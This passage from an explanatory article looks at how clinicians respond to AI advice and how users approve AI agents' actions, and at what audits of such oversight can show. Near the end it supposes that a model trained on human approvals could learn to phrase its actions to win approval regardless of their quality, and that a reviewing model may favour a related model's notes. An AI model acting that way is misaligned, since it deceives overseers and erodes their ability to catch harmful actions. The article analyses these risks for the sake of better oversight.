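| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The 28.4% in the last row is the share of all decisions that the panel considered justified, including decisions to follow the advice. It is therefore not comparable with the figures for medication alerts, which cover only overrides. The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions the clinician followed at least part of the advice. The share of rejections that were justified can't be worked out from these totals and could be anywhere from none to all.

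At least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved partial compliance, because rejections and cases of full compliance totaled only 427. A red alert can contain several recommendations, and a clinician may follow only some of them, for example by correcting the diagnosis but skipping the follow-up test. An override log records only whether the clinician went ahead, so it cannot show partial compliance.

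Distrust is a poor explanation for the low rate of full compliance. When more than nine in ten warnings are right, the signal detection model used earlier for distrust predicts that a sensible clinician would act on nearly all of them. However, advice can be safe and appropriate but of little use, just as most of the correct drug warnings at the Erlangen hospital did not matter to the patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

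One of the helpful alerts was a yellow one that Njeri could have ignored. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, which looked like a cold, but the alert recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Fading use in an Israeli emergency department

SHAKED is a system built on several language models at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. *From a Stroke Mimic to Suspected Abuse* (Hadar, 2026, ynet) reports that it analyses emergency patients' data in real time and looks for cases that doctors might miss. A study in Nature Medicine compared two parallel emergency units, one with the system and one without, over four weeks and 1,138 patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

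Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, though with a sample that small, the true share of inappropriate outputs could still be about 5%. The researchers found no injuries from the system and no effect on how long patients stayed, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 13% chance eight hours later. Yesil attributes the four-week decline to fatigue during shifts. But every shift starts again at hour one, so this fatigue cannot explain a decline over several weeks unless the shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases were worth the effort. The second explanation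 has some support, since the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, just as Penda's clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of AI Consult. A doctor who doesn't open it never sees the advice, so this is different from overriding an alert. Clinicians learn to ignore medication alerts that are mostly irrelevant, but these doctors lost interest in a system that was almost always right, which shows that accuracy alone does not keep their attention.

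### When the advice is wrong

A clinician who accepts bad advice can make a worse decision than they would have made alone, while one who ignores good advice is no worse off than if they had never received it. Automation bias has therefore become a common subject of experiments with language models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's advice unaltered. For the others, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six.

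| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups got sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice diagnosed the other three correctly only about 62% of the time. Evidently, neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model protected them. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

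The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors are better off with a model that is sometimes wrong. Errors appeared in half the cases, far more often than Penda's reviewers found them. The doctors may also have been less careful than usual because no real patient depended on them.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. According to the review, fluent and confident text might make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

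These results seem to conflict with those from Kenya, where clinicians were slow to accept good advice. One possible explanation is that clinicians tend to choose whichever response lets them move on with less effort. A red alert arrives after the clinician has already decided, so heeding it means extra work, while accepting a diagnosis suggested before the decision saves work.

Doctors who rely on a model may also lose the ability to think without help, as Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, has warned. In ynet's *Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), Shelly suggests building these systems to leave one step of each decision to the doctor. This would also make it harder to approve a recommendation without thinking, though it would add work to every decision.

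### Whether clinicians can check the basis of the advice

A US law passed in 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on these rules in January 2026, recommends a plain-language explanation of how the software works and what data it uses.

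The condition is that the software is meant to make the review possible. It does not require evidence that clinicians do it, and the studies above suggest that many would not. A useful review also takes time, the right information and enough skill to notice an error.

Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle. The FDA's guidance excludes software for time-critical decisions because a clinician would have too little time to review the basis for its advice. Ordinary work is also hurried. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and the SHAKED doctors used the system less as their shifts went on.

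The information is available for some kinds of advice. In an example from OpenAI, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis and AI Consult pointed out that the patient also had anaemia. The model cited a haemoglobin level of 9.9 and unusually small red blood cells, both already in the patient's record. Anyone trained to read a blood count could check the claim in seconds. Njeri could likewise listen to the boy's heart to test the advice about it. The FDA's premise is reasonable for advice that directs the clinician to a fact in this way.

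Other advice is a judgement based on many facts at once, such as a recommendation to treat one illness before another. A rule-based alert can show the rule that triggered it, but a language model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation. A clinician can judge whether the stated reasons are convincing, but this is a weaker check than seeing the rule behind an alert.

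*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Showing the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The review also found that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, so the clinicians with the most to gain from good advice are also the least reliable at catching errors.

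The FDA's rules do not apply in Kenya, where the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial there still tests the premise under favourable conditions, because the clinicians made every decision themselves and each alert came with a reason. But the expert panel judged 72% of their responses to red alerts unjustified.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents face a similar task. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out work in several steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault. Many agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. The user can approve or refuse the step, much as a doctor can override an alert or change the order.

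Anthropic, an AI company, reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Many medication alert systems have similar override rates, for a similar reason. Approving a request and dismissing an alert each take one click, let the work continue and are usually correct.

However, a doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert has ignored a correct warning. A user who wrongly approves an action has made the opposite mistake of trusting a machine that was wrong, much like the nurse at UCSF who trusted the barcode scan.

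The approval rate does not show how well users supervise the agent. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the user refuses 700 (7%). Those 700 refusals could include all 20 harmful requests or none. How many they include depends on how well the user can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which signal detection theory measures as d′. The table shows the expected result for four hypothetical users who all approve 93% of requests.

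| User's ability to tell harmful from harmless (d′) | Harmful actions refused | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 |
| 0 (guessing) | 1 | 19 |

Reviewing takes a long time even for a capable user. If it takes 30 seconds to read a request carefully, 10,000 requests take 83 hours. The user with a d′ of 1.5 would refuse one harmful action for about every eight hours of reading, and would refuse about 690 harmless actions over the full 83 hours. Many users would stop reading carefully long before the end, and their d′ would fall.

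Anthropic has also found that experienced users let the agent work without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users, but interrupted it more often while it was working. Some may have switched from reviewing every step to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. The figures do not show whether they caught more of the agent's harmful actions.

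### What carries over from medication alerts

In both kinds of review, a low base rate of harmful actions means that most warnings and refusals will concern harmless ones, and that asking for permission more often will mainly add interruptions. The most direct remedy is to ask only about actions that could do serious or irreversible damage. This is tiering, and it has the same weakness, because nobody reviews a harmful action that was sorted into the wrong tier.

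Hospitals learned little from override rates until reviewers read patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. A company that uses AI agents would similarly need to examine a sample of both approved and refused actions. Random samples are inefficient when harm is rare. If 20 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 300 is more likely than not to contain none of them.

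A company could learn more by inserting harmful requests in a safe test environment and counting how many its reviewers approve. With fifty such requests, it could estimate the reviewers' success rate to within about 14 percentage points. Hospitals use the same idea to test their software, rather than their staff, when they enter simulated prescriptions.

Few organisations seem to keep checking their reviewers after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None of the studies reported a formal arrangement for continuing oversight by clinicians. Some of the hospitals may have had one that the studies did not mention, so the article's claim that oversight "vanishes" is too strong.

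### What does not carry over

Human review works well for medication alerts because the doctor usually has more information about the patient than the software does. An advanced AI system may have more knowledge than the person reviewing its work, which would weaken the usual reason for giving that person the final decision.

Doctors do not necessarily perform better when given a capable model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well on its own. A later trial on patient care tasks found a modest improvement. A reviewer who cannot tell when a stronger system is right can do as much harm by overruling it as by approving its mistakes.

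A less able reviewer may still have information that the system lacks. A user knows what they asked an agent to do and can notice that it is deleting files they never mentioned. A nurse can see that a patient looks worse. Human review is more useful for catching problems like these than for judging a long technical argument.

Another difference is that developers may train a language model on people's approvals, whereas a drug database does not change in response to what doctors accept. A model trained this way could learn to describe its actions in ways that win approval, whether or not the actions are good. People would then refuse fewer of its actions, even though its work had stayed the same or got worse.

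The hardest problem is that reviewers often don't agree on the right answer. An audit of overrides needs reviewers who can say what the right decision was. Pharmacists reading charts usually agree with each other, but when two physicians reviewing AI Consult rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. The visits were ordinary primary care, mostly for infections and other common complaints. Experts are likely to disagree more about work at the limits of current knowledge.

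Patients' outcomes could settle some of these disagreements, but the Kenyan trial enrolled nearly 10,000 people and still did not show whether the advice prevented treatment failures. Software is easier to check, because engineers can test an agent's code and find many faults within minutes. They have no such test for a security weakness that nobody has thought of, or for advice about a decision whose results will take years to appear.

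Another option is to have one model review another's work. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same instructions as their physician raters. Each model agreed with the physicians on whether a patient's history contained an error slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. But AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 19% and 22% according to the models' ratings, compared with 13% according to the physicians'. The models may have rated more consistently, or they may have favoured notes written with the help of a related model. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no agreed answers to check the ratings against.
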